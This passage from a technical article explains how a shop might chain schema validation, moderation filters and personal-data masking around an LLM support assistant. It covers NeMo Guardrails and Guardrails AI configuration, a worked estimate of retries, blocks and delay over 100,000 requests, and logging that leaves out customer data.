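Streaming a structured ticket also risks showing the customer a reply from a ticket that the validator later rejects. OpenAI's structured-output mode writes fields in schema order, and a program can display each one as it arrives. The shop's schema begins with `reply`, so the customer could read "We will refund the full price" before the model has written the order number. Moving `reply` to the end would let the program check the other three fields first.

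The shop doesn't need to stream. A reply of 600 characters is about 150 English tokens, so it would fit in one of NVIDIA's default chunks. The customer would wait a few seconds for the full reply.

### Writing the sequence in a toolkit

NeMo Guardrails calls its checks "rails" and sorts them by when they run. Input rails check the user's message, retrieval rails check documents that the program has looked up, dialog rails control the conversation, execution rails check tool calls, and output rails check the reply. A configuration for the shop might be:

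```yaml
rails:
  input:
    flows:
      - openai moderation
      - mask sensitive data on input
  output:
    flows:
      - self check output
      - mask sensitive data on output
```

The first input rail calls OpenAI's moderation service, and `self check output` uses a language model to judge the reply. NVIDIA's examples of output rails cover harmful content, factual accuracy and personal data but not schemas. The shop's own code should therefore parse and validate the ticket, then pass only the reply to the output rails.

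The ready-made responses also need attention. NVIDIA's *OpenAI Moderations API* gives an example that stops the conversation if the moderation service flags a message for violence, then replies, "I will not engage in any abusive or harmful behavior." A customer who reported that a kettle had scalded their daughter could receive this answer. Another example on the same page blocks any flagged message before comparing the violence score with a threshold of 0.5, so raising the threshold won't make the filter more lenient.

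Guardrails AI's toolkit instead attaches an action to each check. Guardrails AI's *OnFail Actions* shows what each one does when a model writes "damn you!" and a check for toxic language fails:

| Action | Result |
|---|---|
| `noop` | Returns "damn you!" and logs the failure |
| `exception` | Raises an error for the surrounding program to handle |
| `reask` | Asks the model again, with the error message |
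| `fix` | Returns "you!" |
| `filter` or `refrain` | Returns nothing |
| `fix_reask` | Fixes the text, checks it again, and asks the model again if it still fails |

The "fixed" text contains no swearing, but it isn't a usable reply. In structured data, the `filter` action removes only the field that failed, so the shop's ticket would lose its reply and no longer match the schema.

The shop's sequence could look like this, using the `Ticket` class from the schema check:

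```python
context = {"prices": prices}
ticket = Ticket.model_validate_json(text, context=context)

guard = (
    Guard()
    .use(ToxicLanguage(on_fail="exception"))
    .use(DetectPII(pii_entities="pii", on_fail="fix"))
)
checked = guard.validate(ticket.reply)

ticket = Ticket.model_validate(
    {**ticket.model_dump(), "reply": checked.validated_output},
    context=context,
)
```

The first validation checks the model's ticket and the second checks the ticket after masking. This version also masks the customer's own details, so a real product would need an exemption for them.

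Guardrails AI's *Error and Remediation* recommends exceptions for complicated products, because the surrounding program can then respond differently to each failure. Of the actions in the table, only `noop` and `exception` work with streaming.

### What happens to 100,000 requests

Suppose the shop receives 100,000 requests. The model's first ticket fails validation 5% of the time, and one retry repairs 90% of those failures. The filter then flags 1% of the valid tickets, and the program blocks the flagged tickets without retrying.

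| Stage | Tickets | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 100,000 | 95,000 valid, 5,000 invalid |
| One retry | 5,000 | 4,500 valid, 500 to staff |
| Filter | 99,500 | 98,505 delivered, 995 blocked and sent to staff |

The shop pays for 105,000 model calls and delivers 98.5% of the replies automatically. Staff handle the other 1,495, which takes about 25 hours at one minute each.

If a model call takes 2 seconds and the output filter takes 0.1 seconds, the retries add 5,000 × 2 = 10,000 seconds of delay and the output filter adds 99,500 × 0.1 = 9,950 seconds, for an average of 0.2 seconds per request. The input filter adds no delay because it finishes before the model does, and validation takes no measurable time. The checks add 0.1 seconds for 95% of customers, but those whose ticket needs a successful retry wait an extra 2.1 seconds.

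Running the filter before the validator would require 104,950 filter calls instead of 99,500, because the program would filter some tickets that it later replaces. That is only about 5% more, so the stronger reason for validating first is that the filter can then check the parsed reply.

If a second retry also repaired 90% of the tickets, 500 extra calls would produce 450 more valid tickets. The real figure would probably be lower, since tickets that fail twice are likely to be difficult. Improving the filter would still help more customers, because the filter accounts for two-thirds of the undelivered replies. If one reply in 1,000 is harmful and the filter catches 84% of those, only about 84 of the 995 blocked replies are harmful. The other 911 are false positives that leave customers waiting for staff, and about 16 customers receive a harmful reply.

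### Logging without personal data

The shop needs logs to find out which check caused a failure, but it rarely needs the text. A record for one request could be:

```json
{
  "request_id": "7f3c91d2",
  "versions": {"model": "m14", "schema": "s6", "filter": "f3"},
  "stop_reasons": ["stop", "stop"],
  "validation_errors": [{"field": "category", "type": "literal_error"}],
  "filter": {"completed": true, "harassment": 0.91},
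  "masked": {"private_phone": 1},
  "action": "blocked_sent_to_staff",
  "milliseconds": {"model": 4100, "filter": 95}
}
```

The request number should be random, because an order number or email address would identify the customer. The validation errors include the field and the error type but omit the rejected value, which may contain personal data. Two stop reasons mean the model made two attempts.

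The version numbers help to explain sudden changes. If `content-filter` stops jump on the day the schema changes from s5 to s6, the developers should check the schema first, before looking for a change in customer behavior. The `completed` field distinguishes a low score from a check that never ran. This distinction matters when the shop tests a new filter without enforcing its verdicts, which Databricks calls "Log" mode, because a check that fails in that mode silently lets the text through.

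eBay's system records its measurements after it has returned the document, so that logging doesn't delay the request. Uber's routine logs leave out prompts and replies. When engineers need real text for debugging, they keep a limited sample, remove or reduce sensitive content, restrict access and delete the sample after a set time.

Developers should check what a vendor's logs contain before switching them on. Databricks' optional inference tables store the text of requests and replies, including the original version of a reply that a guardrail blocked. A personal-data filter could therefore stop an address from reaching a customer while the table keeps a copy. The inference endpoint's table also leaves out requests that an input guardrail blocked, since they never reached the model, so a block rate calculated from that table alone will be too low. The separate usage records include the blocked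 requests.
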